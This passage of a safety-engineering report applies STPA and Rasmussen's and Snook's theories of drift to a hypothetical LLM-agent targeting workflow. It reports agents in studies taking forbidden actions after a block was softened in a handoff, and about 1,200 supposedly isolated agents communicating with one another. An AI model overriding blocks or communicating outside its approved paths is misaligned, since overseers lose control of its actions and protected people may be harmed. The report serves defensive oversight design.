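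The second agent should also work without seeing the first one's answer. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, list "conformity bias", in which agents reinforce one another's errors, among six main ways that multi-agent systems fail. They treat it separately from the shared weaknesses of agents built on similar models, and a second site-status agent could have both problems. Some evidence suggests that models are especially bad at checking their own work. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) cites a 2025 test in which 14 open models missed 64.5% of their own errors when checking their work, but caught the same errors in text that came from outside.

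*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared pairs of reviews on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts containing 150 planted errors. Two fresh reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of the errors. One review by that model and one by a leading model from another company found 56.7%. This was not significantly better than two reviews by the other company's model, so the mixed pair may have done better only because that model is a better reviewer. The single-author paper has not been peer reviewed, and Song discarded one set of results because it was unclear whether they were genuine model output. If the numbers are roughly right, even the mixed pair missed more than 40% of the errors.

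The version with the old copy of the list leads to this requirement:

*Every clearance must state the coordinates it covers and the version of the list behind it. Software must refuse to release a draft if the coordinates differ from those in the draft or if an entry near the site has changed since that version.*

This rule would also stop the timed release, in which a clearance for the yard became attached to the warehouse. The rule counts only list changes "near the site" because, if any change to the list cancelled every clearance, a busy steward could keep the workflow from ever finishing a package. Testers can check the rule by changing an entry or a coordinate at each stage of a run and trying to release the draft.

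It does not help when both agents misread the current entry. To cover that case, the headquarters needs to limit how many protected sites may get past both checks, and to test the agents together. In a test with 1,000 planted protected sites, two or three would get past both agents if their errors were independent, and about 30 would with the assumed overlap. The test set needs awkward entries, such as old names and addresses on the wrong street. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* advises remeasuring a checker's errors whenever the model that generates the work changes, and the headquarters should do the same when either site-status agent changes.

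Ordinary software would probably be a more useful second check than another language model, because it could block anything within 200 metres of a listed site without interpreting names or addresses. Errors in the list would still affect it, but the agents' misreadings would not. It would have detected the clinic if the gate's coordinates were within 200 metres of the warehouse.

### The clinic joins the list after the package has gone

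At 9:00, the reviewer forwards a package that includes the warehouse. At 9:10, the relief organisation tells the steward about the clinic, and the steward adds it to the list. The site-status agent finds the new entry and sends a block to the drafting agent, which has already finished. At 9:20, the commander approves the attack.

Here the unsafe control action is "The commander approves an option when its site is on the protected-site list (wrong site)". The site-status agent gave the right command, but it went no further than the drafting agent. The commander and the steward also have wrong process models. The commander thinks the warehouse is clear, and the steward thinks listing the clinic has protected it. Neither receives feedback that would correct the error.

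The drawing already shows this gap. Experiments are more useful for judging the tempting fix of having an agent message the commander about the change. The message might read "new listing near the crossing, confirm if time allows".

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, studied this kind of weakening in 1,296 runs of synthetic office tasks. In each run, one agent correctly identified a reason to block an action, such as a missing security approval. A second step rewrote the finding as a handoff, and another agent chose what to do. When the handoff kept the original block, no agent took the forbidden action. After several rounds of compression, 97.2% of the blocks were no longer stated as binding, and the agent took the forbidden action in 31.9% of runs. When the handoff left the unresolved approval for the next agent to deal with, fewer blocks were weakened in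 this way (76.7%), but forbidden actions rose to 60.8%. In one example, the handoff still mentioned the approval but called it a formality.

These handoffs deliberately included pressures such as deadlines and repeated assurances of low risk, so the rates don't show how often blocks weaken in ordinary use. Permissions also stayed fixed throughout each task, whereas the clinic's status changes. The clinic case is closer to several 2026 studies, cited by Liu, in which agents relied on stored information that current evidence contradicted. But Sun and colleagues do show that a reader can see a warning and still not treat it as a reason to stop. Combined with the results on certainty, this means that rewriting can make an attack more likely, both by making an identification sound more certain and by making a restriction sound weaker.

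The requirement is a recall:

*When a site's status changes, software must suspend every option and approved order that names a location near it, notify everyone who holds one, and alert a duty officer if anyone has not acknowledged the notice within a set time.*

The version check could run again when the commander tries to approve an option, which would have stopped the attack at 9:20. The check can't help after approval, so the recall has to reach the unit. The headquarters needs a register of who holds each package and which locations it names. Someone must also have the authority to order the unit to halt, a command that the original drawing lacked.

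A tester can add a clinic to the list before the reviewer forwards the package, before the commander opens it, just after approval, and after the unit has received the order. The workflow passes if nobody can approve the suspended option and the unit gets the halt within the time limit. The test should also include a unit whose radio is off, because the software can't confirm a halt the unit hasn't received. The software also can't withdraw printed copies or orders passed on by voice, so the duty officer needs to know who might have them.

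### Rules in software and instructions in a prompt

The headquarters could put any of these requirements into an agent's prompt, for example "Never release a draft with an outdated clearance". The agent would probably comply most of the time, but it could not skip a check run by a separate program.

Sun and colleagues tested whether prompts could stop agents from taking a forbidden action after a damaged handoff. They gave each of 64 damaged handoffs to two agents, for 128 runs. Without an added prompt, the agents took the forbidden action in 85.2% of runs. A prompt to check for authorisation reduced this to 1.6%, and a stricter prompt reduced it to zero, although zero in 128 runs is still compatible with a true rate of about 2%. The prompts did not repair the handoffs, 95.3% of which still failed to present the block as a block. Another agent reading the same handoff without the prompt could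 therefore make the original mistake.

Restoring four fields to the handoff also reduced forbidden actions to zero. The fields stated that the action must stop, what was missing, who could resolve it, and what the agent could safely do instead. With them, agents recognised the block in 99.2% of runs, up from 6.2%. The stop field had the largest effect. Without it, recognition fell to 40.6% and forbidden actions rose to 7.0%. This is a reason for the headquarters to send a protected status as a fixed field that software copies, with "do not attack" stated outright, rather than as a sentence for the next agent to interpret. None of these trials included a program that blocked the action itself.

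Doshi and colleagues propose such a program in a January 2026 paper that combines STPA with information-flow control. In information-flow control, data carries labels, and software blocks it from going anywhere the rules forbid. Analysts turn the requirements they derive with STPA into exact rules about which data may reach which tool and in what order. Doshi and colleagues would extend the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to tools, to require a declaration of what each tool can do, whether its data is confidential, and how far its output can be trusted.

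They sort the rules into four types, which would also suit the headquarters:

| Type of rule | Headquarters example |
|---|---|
| Always refuse | A draft may not go to the reviewer with a clearance for different coordinates. |
| Always require | Every change to the list must trigger a notice to everyone who holds an affected package. |
| Allow without asking | The summariser may read any incoming report. |
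| Ask a person | A named person must confirm any change from "possible" to "confirmed" that does not come from a new report. |

The "always require" rule comes almost directly from their calendar agent, which must email every attendee after it changes a meeting. Their labels also pass from one piece of information to anything derived from it. If labels recorded uncertainty in the same way, a summary of a "possible" sighting would also be labelled "possible". However, it is hard to determine which information each part of a summary came from. If the summariser reads 40 reports and one is tentative, software designed to be cautious would mark the whole summary as tentative, and staff would soon learn to ignore the label. Keeping a separate record for each identification avoids most of this problem.

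Doshi and colleagues tested the idea only in a formal model. They described the calendar agent, its tools and the rules in Alloy, a language for modelling software, and had a program search every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. The program quickly found sequences that leaked private information when the rules were left out, but none when they were included. Useful sequences, such as rescheduling a meeting and telling the participants, still worked under the rules. This is good evidence that the rules are consistent and do what they should in the model, but it isn't evidence about a working system, because the program that would intercept real tool calls was still a plan and the model assumed the labels were right. Doshi and colleagues also say that some high-stakes settings may call for agents with very little autonomy, or none at all.

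Software can enforce a rule only on data it can read reliably, such as coordinates, times, list versions and fixed fields. It can't easily detect whether a sentence like "the building is usually empty at night" makes a doubtful option look acceptable. The headquarters will have to rely on prompts and human review for some of these cases, and measure how often those safeguards fail. The tests should also include sites that should pass, because a program that rejected every draft would satisfy all the requirements above.

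## How safe practice erodes: Rasmussen's boundary and Snook's practical drift

A hazard analysis assumes that people will keep working as they did when the analysts studied them. At the headquarters, it assumes that the reviewer will keep opening the source reports and that the duty officer will keep chasing units that have not acknowledged a recall. Both habits take time, and on most days nothing would go wrong without them. Drift is the gradual movement of normal practice toward unsafe operation. The two best-known explanations of drift, Rasmussen's and Snook's, give different causes and therefore suggest different ways to stop it.

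### Three boundaries and two pressures

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, draws on several decades of research into industrial risk at Risø, a Danish national laboratory. He begins by noting that no instruction covers everything about a job. Its writer can't foresee every local condition, and usually treats the task as if the worker had nothing else to do at the time. Workers fill the gaps themselves, so in practice nobody follows the rules to the letter, and civil servants can even go on strike by following them exactly.

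Three boundaries limit workers' remaining freedom. The organisation cannot cover its costs beyond the boundary of economic failure, and people cannot keep up with the work beyond the boundary of unacceptable workload. They can lose control of the work beyond the boundary of functionally acceptable performance, and an accident may follow if they can't regain it.

Managers press for efficiency, which moves the work away from economic failure, and workers look for easier methods, which moves it away from an unacceptable workload. Both pressures also move the work toward the boundary of acceptable performance. Safety campaigns push the other way, but Rasmussen thinks they help only while someone keeps them going.

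Rasmussen compares the variation in daily work to Brownian motion, the random jostling of molecules in a gas. Someone skips a step because a colleague is away, or changes the order because a tool is missing. If the change saves effort and nothing bad happens, the worker will probably do it again. Risk can grow without anyone choosing it, because shortcuts arise by chance and the two pressures favour the ones that save time or money.

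### Why layered defences hide their own decay

Hazardous plants usually have several defences, so that one mistake cannot cause a disaster. But when one defence lapses, the others still prevent accidents, so nobody notices the lapse.

Suppose workers at a plant make 50 dangerous errors a year, and two independent checks each catch 99% of them. One error in 10,000 gets past both checks, so the plant has an accident about once in 200 years. If the crew that does the first check stops, the plant will have an accident about once in two years. But the next year still has a 60% chance of passing without one, and the crew will have saved a lot of time. If a second crew then drops the other check, also to save time, all 50 errors get through.

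The second crew's shortcut would have been much less dangerous if the first crew had still been doing its check. This is why Rasmussen argues that one person's safe limit depends on what other people are doing. In a large organisation, those people may work in other departments and may have made their changes years earlier.

Rasmussen's example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in March 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. He drew a causal tree with two main branches, one for the ship's stability and one for docking. On the stability branch, the shipyard had added heavy equipment, truck companies routinely overloaded their vehicles, and the ferry carried too many passengers. On the docking branch, the company had transferred the ship to Zeebrugge, where the berth differed from the one at Calais, so the docking procedure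 changed. Under time pressure, the crew also developed unsafe working patterns and rules of thumb.

An accident analyst can look at the whole tree at once, but the people who worked on ship design, harbour design, cargo, passengers, scheduling and sailing each saw only a small part. Someone selling tickets had no reason to think about the berth at Zeebrugge. All of them were trying to keep costs down as a normal part of their jobs.

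### Why Rasmussen distrusts the single decision

An investigator who works back from the capsizing reaches a crew member who should have closed the doors. Rasmussen objects to stopping there, and more generally to studying decisions one at a time. In his field studies, he found decisions very hard to isolate. People who know a job well choose among familiar actions, using only the information they need to tell those actions apart. A crew may therefore come to accept more risk without ever making a distinct decision that an investigator could date.

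Finding a broken rule doesn't establish the cause of an accident either. Practice always departs from the rules somewhere, so an investigator can find a violation after almost any accident. That helps explain why accident reviews blame human error in 70% to 80% of cases, by the figures he cites.

Rasmussen's boldest claim is that removing the "root cause" would very likely have only postponed the accident. Once many people have used up the safety margins, an ordinary variation in somebody else's work can set off the same disaster later. He therefore prefers to describe the boundaries and pressures, as a physicist can describe a gas without following each molecule. The claim is plausible for the ferry, but nobody can rerun the company's history to check it. Correcting the final failure before an accident can also be worth the money. A light on the bridge that showed whether the bow doors were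 open would probably have saved those passengers, even though it would have done nothing about the overloading.

### Snook's four states

Snook, a lieutenant colonel who had been a victim of friendly fire, defines practical drift as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". His explanation combines two things that change over time: whether people act on the written rules or on what the immediate task seems to need, and how closely units depend on one another, which is called coupling. Tightly coupled units affect each other immediately, while loosely coupled units can mostly work independently.

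Together these give four states, which an organisation passes through in order. Bisbey's undergraduate thesis, *Toward a Theory of Practical Drift in Teams* (2014), describes the sequence in detail.

| State | People act on | Coupling | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed | Rules | Tight | Planners write procedures for the worst case, in which every unit depends on the others. |
| Engineered | Rules | Loose | Units follow these procedures on ordinary days, when they rarely need one another. |
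| Applied | The task | Loose | Each unit settles into a version that suits its own work. |
| Failed | The task | Tight | An unusual event makes the units depend on one another, and their versions do not fit together. |

Planners have good reason to write too many rules. People will blame them for an accident that another rule might have prevented, but probably not for the time an unnecessary rule wastes. Staff then have to choose between following the whole procedure and getting the work done. The engineered state is therefore unstable and gives way to the applied state as people drop steps that seem pointless.

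The applied state is stable only in the sense that it lasts. Nobody has a reason to change it, because the work goes smoothly and each uneventful day makes the adapted practice look sounder. In time people follow the practice without thinking, and an organisation can stay in this state for years with its emergency procedures out of use.

Bisbey argues that adding rules after a failure, though the natural response, restarts the cycle because the longer procedure suits everyday work even less well than the old one did.

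### When units suddenly need one another

While units barely interact, each one tests its shortcuts only against its own work. It keeps the shortcuts that cause it no trouble, and nobody finds out whether they are compatible with other units' shortcuts. When the units suddenly have to work together, each must predict what the others will do, with no time to ask. The written procedure is all they have in common, so each unit assumes that the others are following the procedure, even though it has stopped doing so itself.

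The AWACS crews' habit of leaving helicopters with the en-route controller was a shortcut of this kind. The crew did the same on the morning of the shootdown, but this time the fighters depended on the skipped handoff to operate safely.

Coupling can also tighten without an emergency. *Going solid* (Cook and Rasmussen, 2005) describes a large American hospital that had been almost full for weeks. Near the end of an operation, a nurse called the recovery room to say that a patient was coming and learned there was no space. One recovery bed held a patient who should have gone to intensive care. The intensive care bed held a patient well enough for an ordinary ward, and the ward bed held a patient who was ready to go home but was waiting for a relative to collect him, so the surgical patient's next move depended on when that relative arrived.

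With a few spare beds, the recovery room could have absorbed the delay. The title comes from nuclear engineers' slang for a boiler that has filled completely with water, which makes it suddenly much harder to control. Staff sometimes made the shortage worse, for example by claiming that an empty bed was being cleaned, or by keeping a recovered patient in intensive care to save the bed for someone else.

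Cook and Rasmussen represent this as a sudden increase in the size of the system's movements. An organisation that has drifted close to the boundary may stay safe if its daily variations are small. If coupling tightens, a minor delay can carry it across the boundary. This combines the two explanations, with drift reducing the margin and coupling enlarging the disturbances it has to absorb.

### Where the two theories differ

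Rasmussen attributes drift to pressure to save money and effort. Snook attributes it mainly to rules that were written for the worst case and fit ordinary days badly. Both would expect a busy crew to drop a tedious check. Rasmussen would expect a unit with plenty of time and money to drift more slowly, but Snook would expect it to still drop steps that seem pointless. Snook's account fits the peacetime patrol better because nobody there was trying to make a profit, although the crews did save themselves work.

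Snook concentrates on the practices of working units and the gaps between them, while Rasmussen includes every level up to the legislature. In Rasmussen's map of shipping accidents, a depressed market in the 1980s left underwriters and national authorities competing for ship owners' business, so they could not hold the owners to standards. The bodies that are supposed to stop an organisation from drifting can therefore drift along with it.

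Rasmussen recommends making the boundary visible and letting people practise working near it. He doubts that wider margins last, because people adapt to them, as drivers did with anti-lock brakes. A visible boundary might even make an organisation more efficient, since it would no longer need an excessive margin that people will erode unpredictably. Snook's theory suggests using simpler procedures that people can follow every day, because they will still be following them when an emergency comes. Bisbey adds that procedures should not make teams depend on one another when the work doesn't require it.

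Simpler procedures would have helped the AWACS crew more than a visible boundary, because the crew needed a helicopter handoff easy enough to use routinely. On the ferry, a visible boundary would have helped more, because the loads and passenger numbers could have been compared with what the ship could safely carry.

### Drift without a broken rule

Dekker, in *Why we need new accident models*, uses the phrase "drift into failure" for slow movement toward the edge of safe operation under scarcity and competition. His example is Alaska Airlines flight 261, which crashed into the Pacific in 2000. A nut moving along a threaded rod, the jackscrew, adjusts the horizontal part of this aircraft's tail. Without enough grease the thread wears away, and once it can no longer hold the nut, the pilots can't control the aircraft. The interval between greasings grew over three decades:

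| Year | Flight hours between greasings |
|---|---|
| Mid-1960s | 300–350 |
| 1985 | 700 |
| 1987 | 1,000 |
| 1991 | 1,200 |
| 1994 | 1,600 |
| 1996 | About 2,550 (every eight months, with no limit in hours) |

The airline also checked how far the thread had worn. Between 1985 and 1996, the interval between these checks grew from 2,500 hours to about 9,550. Less grease generally means faster wear, so the airline had more reason to check the thread but was checking it less often.

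Committees of manufacturers, airlines and regulators worked out the maintenance standards, and the regulator agreed to longer intervals between wear checks. Dekker concludes that nobody broke a rule in extending them. An auditor who compared practice with written procedure would have found no drift in the schedule, because the procedure itself had changed, so Snook's definition does not cover this case. The mechanics may also have fallen behind the schedule, since the recovered jackscrew showed no sign of adequate greasing at the previous interval.

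Dekker attributes this to unequal feedback. Managers can immediately measure the time and money a longer interval saves, but nobody can easily measure how much safety is lost. Each safe landing then looks like evidence that the longer interval is fine. The airline did not require mechanics to record their wear measurements, so nobody could see a trend. In 1997, the wear on the accident aircraft was at the permitted limit of 0.040 inches. Another check a few days later gave a better reading, and the airline returned the aircraft to service with the same parts.

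Incident reports were unlikely to reveal the problem either, because by 1996 the schedule itself called for more than 2,500 hours between wear checks, a gap that might have counted as an incident before 1985.

### How STAMP takes drift in

STAMP's developers adopted the idea that systems move toward high risk over time. *Advancing a sociotechnical systems approach to workplace safety*, a review of the field, credits Rasmussen with this idea and notes that most engineers see the systems they build as static. In STAMP's terms, drift means controllers gradually stop enforcing a safety constraint they used to enforce.

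On the Alaska aircraft, the constraint was that the thread must be thick enough to hold the tail. Greasing was the control action, and measuring the wear was the feedback. The airline came to do both less often, so its process model of the thread relied on increasingly old information. STAMP fits this case better than comparing practice with procedure does, because an analyst can describe all of this without deciding whether anyone broke a rule.

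STPA deals with drift less directly. Control structures drawn in 1985 and 1996 would have had the same arrows, and both would have included the greasing, with only a number changed. Writing down the assumptions behind the drawing helps only if someone later checks them.

Another option is to add a model of change over time. System dynamics represents quantities that influence one another through feedback loops and calculates how they develop. *A Hybrid Approach to the Creation* combines it with STAMP by basing the model's structure on the safety control structure. The modeller can then ask, for example, what happens to inspections when a budget falls and no accident follows.

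### Simulating Rasmussen's model

In *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem*, Morrison and Wears turned Rasmussen's model into a system-dynamics simulation, which reproduced the drift he had described. They combined cost and workload in one boundary. In *Dynamic Safety Modelling for Ship Management Performance*, Nizar, Nakamura and colleagues (2022) separated the two again, because shipping managers ashore press for efficiency while crews at sea look for ways to reduce their workload.

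Their version places a company's operations on a scale where higher is safer. Safety pressure pushes operations up the scale, and efficiency pressure pushes them down. Variations in daily work, called excursions, temporarily move them lower. If an excursion crosses the safety boundary, an accident happens. The company sets a limit above that boundary, called the marginal boundary, because it doesn't know where the safety boundary is.

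Crossing only the marginal boundary counts as a near miss. The company pulls back at once, but it also learns that it can go that low without an accident, so it lowers the marginal boundary. The lower boundary then produces less safety pressure, and operations settle closer to danger. Managers also come to expect cheaper operations, which increases efficiency pressure. That raises the crew's workload, and the crew takes more shortcuts.

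Nizar and colleagues compared managers who could not see the crew's shortcuts with managers who could. They ran the simulation 100 times for each case and length of time. The average number of accidents per run was:

| Simulated time | Managers cannot see shortcuts | Managers can see shortcuts | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.40 | 0.26 | 35% |
| 4 years | 3.12 | 1.84 | 41% |
| 10 years | 8.56 | 4.99 | 42% |
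| 15 years | 13.10 | 7.79 | 41% |

The one-year difference could be chance, since it is less than twice its standard error, but the differences over longer periods are far too large for that. Subtracting the shorter runs from the longer ones shows that after the first year, the company has about 0.9 accidents a year if managers can't see the shortcuts and a little over 0.5 if they can. Neither rate rises much afterwards. The simulated company seems to reach the edge within about a year and then stay there, whereas the intervals at Alaska took three decades to grow.

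The variables have no real units, and Nizar and colleagues chose their values from theory and assumption, so these numbers are not forecasts. The benefit of seeing the shortcuts also follows fairly directly from the model's design, in which managers who see them use that information to set the pressures. The simulation does show that Rasmussen's forces, written as equations, are enough to produce drift without anyone being careless. Testing whether real companies behave this way would require actual data, which Nizar and colleagues say future studies need.

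### Whether anyone can see drift before the accident

Researchers have mostly found drift by working back from disasters. Bisbey noted in 2014 that everything known about practical drift came from reactions to accidents, and that direct empirical research was lacking. Working backwards will turn up drift whether or not it causes accidents, because practice changes everywhere. Airlines, for example, extend the maintenance intervals of many parts that never fail. To find out whether drift predicts accidents, researchers would have to follow organisations that had drifted and similar ones that had not, and count the accidents in both groups.

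The best reply to the hindsight objection is that some of the change was recorded long before the crash. Comparing the 1996 greasing schedule with the original recommendation would have shown that the interval was more than seven times as long. The schedule alone would not have shown that this was dangerous, but a record of the wear measurements might have. The objection therefore seriously weakens the claim that drift causes accidents, but it is a much weaker argument against keeping records of how practice changes.

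### Whether anyone can locate the boundary

Cook and Rasmussen concede that only accidents show unambiguously where the boundary is. The boundary can also move when another department changes its practice. Rasmussen's familiar diagram makes locating the boundary look easier than it is, because it resembles a chart on which one could plot a system's position. *Transgressing the boundaries* (2021), a post on the blog Surfing Complexity, points out that Rasmussen was describing the space in which people work.

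Krasnovsky (2026), in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen*, explains why drift in software is hard to measure even with plenty of data. Many useful signals are shares of a total, such as how a team divides its effort, so when one share rises, another has to fall. Suppose a maintenance team spends 60 hours on inspections and 40 on repairs. If repairs fall to 20 hours, inspections rise from 60% to 75% of the work, although the team still spends 60 hours on them. Under standard anomaly detection, a harmless shift like this can look like growing risk. Software also changes so often that a monitoring scheme may be out of date before the rare event it was meant to predict occurs. Krasnovsky proposes measuring drift with a method suited to shares, but has yet to show that it predicts failures.

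Engineers can calculate a limit for some systems, such as a worn thread or an overloaded ferry. For power plants and similar installations, Rasmussen suggests monitoring whether the assumptions behind the original risk analysis still hold. He accepted in 1997 that finding the boundaries of less structured work was still a research problem.

Where nobody can calculate a limit, an organisation can track how far its practice has moved and how much it varies from day to day. It can also ask different departments how close they think they are to the limit. Cook and Rasmussen treat disagreement on this as an obstacle to managing safety, and managers can discover it without an accident. None of these measures shows whether the next shortcut is the dangerous one, so it is hard to justify spending money to reverse a change that has caused no trouble so far.

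### Departures that make work safer

People often depart from procedure for good reasons, and some of the evidence comes from the drift theorists. Rasmussen cites studies in which nuclear plant operators repeatedly modified their instructions, and he considers their violations quite rational given the workload and timing. In northern Iraq, the F-16 squadron leader's effort to get the helicopter schedules was also a useful departure. A manager who treated Snook's definition as a rule and closed every gap between practice and procedure would prevent both kinds of departure.

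The best reply is that a departure becomes dangerous when someone else relies on the old practice and doesn't know it has changed. The squadron leader's extra effort took nothing away from anyone. The AWACS crews' habit of skipping the handoff left the zone controller without information he needed. Both departed from what an outsider would have expected from the formal arrangements, so the size of the departure would not have shown which was dangerous.

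A person taking a shortcut often doesn't know who relies on the skipped step. A crew can judge whether a shortcut makes its own work harder, but it has to ask other units what they need from it, and they can answer before an accident happens. Before April 1994, for example, a zone controller could have listed the aircraft he expected the en-route controller to hand over, and the two could have compared that list with what crews normally did.

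## Monitoring a fielded workflow for drift

The analysts who drew the headquarters workflow recorded the assumptions that the model supplier gives notice before changing a model and that relief organisations report new clinics within a day. The analysis also depends on assumptions about the staff, such as the reviewer having time to open the source reports. Any of these assumptions can become false once the workflow is in service, and years may pass before an accident reveals the change.

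*A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (Leveson, 2015) turns assumptions like these into leading indicators, which are warning signs that a safety-related assumption has failed or become dangerously weak. Companies had spent decades looking for general indicators, such as maintenance backlogs, with little progress. NASA was collecting 600 metrics a month just before it lost the space shuttle *Columbia*, and none of them helped predict the loss. Leveson starts from the hazard analysis instead, so staff know which assumption a bad reading calls into question. She took the idea from RAND, a think tank that had developed a similar planning method mainly for the US Army.

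She would consider any assumption that could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime, without estimating how likely that is. Almost everything in an agent workflow could plausibly fail, so the list could become very long. But designers can often keep an assumption true, for example with software that rejects a clearance for the wrong coordinates. They can also prepare for its failure, as the recall does for a clinic that joins the list late. Staff then only have to check that these measures still work. An early version of the method identified 250 risks for NASA's new safety organisation, and most did not need continual assessment.

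Each indicator needs an owner. Before the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany, the designers of the aircraft's collision-warning system assumed that airlines trained pilots to follow it even when a ground controller told them otherwise. At one airline this had not been true for a long time, and apparently nobody was checking. Each indicator also needs a response agreed in advance, because people tend to explain away bad news that arrives at an awkward moment. Two years before the 1984 gas release at Bhopal, India, an audit noted most of the practices that led to it, but nobody fixed them.

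The evidence for the method is limited. Engineers tried a related technique at a drinking-water plant and found 43 warning signs, 37 of them new to the plant. The plant's managers adopted 14, which shows that they thought those signs were useful, but not that the signs predict accidents.

### Indicators for the headquarters

A first list for the headquarters might look like this. The thresholds are illustrative. The safety officer is a new post outside the section that produces the options.

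| Assumption | Measure | Threshold | Owner | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer notices when a draft contradicts its sources. | Planted errors caught, out of the last 40 | Fewer than 32 | Safety officer | Reduce the packages per shift and find out what the reviewer has stopped checking. |
| The reviewer has time to read the sources. | Packages per reviewer, each shift | More than 40 | Duty officer | Bring in another reviewer or postpone requests. |
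| Exceptions to the software's refusals are short. | Age of each exception, each week | 30 days | Safety officer | Cancel the exception unless the commander renews it. |
| Prompts and routing rules match those the analysts examined. | Automatic comparison with the approved versions, each day | Any difference | Lead developer | Restore the approved version and recheck packages produced since the change. |
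| Relief organisations report new clinics within a day. | Delay between opening and report, from monthly calls to the organisations | More than a day for any clinic | Data steward | Call daily until reporting recovers, and recheck current options. |
| The supplier gives notice before changing a model. | Model version, recorded in every run | Any change without notice | Lead developer | Stop the workflow until it passes its tests again. |
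| Agents communicate only along the paths in the drawing. | Message and file logs compared with the drawing, each week | Any other path | Safety officer | Close the path, or add it to the drawing and analyse it. |
| Staff use the workflow only for the purpose the analysts examined. | Type of each request | The first request of a new type | Chief of staff | Refuse it until the analysts have examined the new use. |

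METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had been communicating with one another. A headquarters therefore has to check its control structure diagram against logs.

Software can take several of these readings. *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection* (2022) describes how to link STPA's results to programs that monitor for hazards during operation. People still have to choose the thresholds, and those can drift too. When the Bhopal plant turned off the refrigeration that kept its most dangerous chemical cool, staff also raised the temperature at which the alarm sounded. The equivalent at the headquarters would be raising the limit from 40 packages to 60 because the warning kept appearing. Someone other than the indicator's owner should approve any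 such change, and the original value should stay on the page next to the new one.

### What drifts

The reviewer's habits are the most obvious thing to watch, but the workflow can drift in four other ways even if those habits stay the same.

Permissions tend to widen because each exception saves somebody time. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, when the company's coding agent still asked users by default before running a command, 49.5% of active command-line users had created a standing rule that let some commands run without asking. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks, and many of the rules were broad enough to allow practically any command. At the headquarters, an officer might let one unit's packages skip the version check during a network fault and forget to restore it. The table measures the age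 of exceptions because a count of new ones would miss this lapse.

Developers change prompts and routing rules for sensible reasons. For example, they might tell the summariser to write less, or have the orchestrator skip the second site check for "routine" requests. An automatic comparison finds every edit, but only a test of the whole workflow shows whether the edit matters. The comparison has to be against the version the analysts examined. Comparing against last week's version would make each edit in a long series look harmless, much as each extension of the greasing interval looked harmless at Alaska Airlines.

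Data can drift without anyone at the headquarters changing anything. A newly arrived unit may write reports so long that the software cuts off the last lines, or a relief organisation may lose the person who used to call the steward. The number of updates to the protected-site list is a poor measure of drift, because a month without updates could mean that no clinics opened or that nobody reported them. Staff can find out which by calling the organisations.

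A system's purpose can also change. The Maven Smart System, for example, started as a way to connect intelligence work with operations. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* reports that the Pentagon is extending it to logistics, readiness, supply chains and budgeting, partly because the war with Iran revealed a need to plan operations against a 90-day picture of munitions. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it had already replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems. According to CSIS, Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024 and has added many since.

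Neither account reports any harm from this, and one shared picture may well be safer than eight separate ones. But people who use the same data for a new purpose can make new assumptions about it. For example, a supply office might update its missile count once a month, which is often enough for a budget. A planner choosing a weapon may take that count for today's figure. Analysts who had studied only targeting would have no reason to ask how often the supply office updates its records.

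### Whether agents drift or change in steps

*Agent Drift* (2026) describes groups of agents that gradually move away from their intended behaviour although nobody has modified them. It distinguishes changes in what the agents pursue, how well they agree, and which strategies they adopt. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses "drift" more narrowly, to mean divergence from an explicit reference such as a goal, plan or policy. The narrower meaning suits monitoring better because a monitor needs something to compare the behaviour with.

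Neither definition requires the mechanism that Rasmussen described, in which workers keep a shortcut because it saved effort and nothing bad happened. An agent with fixed weights that starts each task with a fresh context carries nothing over from earlier tasks. If it skips a check in 2% of tasks this month, it will skip it in about 2% next month, provided the tasks are similar. That error rate may be dangerous, but it is steady, so a tester can measure it before the workflow enters service.

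If an agent that keeps notes between tasks writes "east bank sightings usually turn out to be friendly", later runs may read the note and check those sightings less carefully. Something similar can happen within a single long run, when an early mistake stays in the context and the agent builds on it. The headquarters could limit both by clearing the notes on a schedule, or by treating them as part of the prompt and comparing them with an approved version.

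Most gradual drift in an agent workflow will probably come from the people around the agents. Developers feel the pressures Rasmussen described when they trim a prompt to save time or money. As in Snook's account, the developers of the summariser and the identification agent may each adjust their own agent until its test results look good, and not learn that the two no longer work together until an unusual report passes through both.

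When a supplier or headquarters replaces a model, it can cause a step change, with many behaviours shifting on the same day. The headquarters may not control the timing. Anthropic's model Claude had powered Maven's language functions. In 2026, a dispute over contract terms led President Trump to order federal agencies to stop using it within six months. CSIS reported that Anthropic was challenging part of the Pentagon's action in court, and that it was unclear which other models would become available in Maven. A headquarters in that position needs to have its tests ready before it learns the replacement date.

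Replacing a model with one of similar accuracy can change how much human review a workflow needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed people to review 29.6% of its work and the other 39.2%. If those shares applied to 240 packages a day, switching from the first system to the second would raise the number reviewed from 71 to 94. At 12 minutes each, the extra 23 reviews would take more than half a shift.

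### The reviewer's eight hours

In an eight-hour shift without breaks, the reviewer can spend 12 minutes on each of 40 packages, but only two minutes on each of 240. The agents could increase the volume sixfold without anyone deciding to weaken the review. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this "oversight saturation" and warns that it can set in unnoticed long before a particular failure gets through.

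The share of packages the reviewer approves is easy to record, but it may not move at all:

| | Quiet day | Busy day |
|---|---|---|
| Packages | 40 | 240 |
| Faulty packages | 1 | 24 |
| Faulty packages the reviewer returns | 1 | 6 |
| Faulty packages that reach the commander | 0 | 18 |
| Approval rate | 97.5% | 97.5% |

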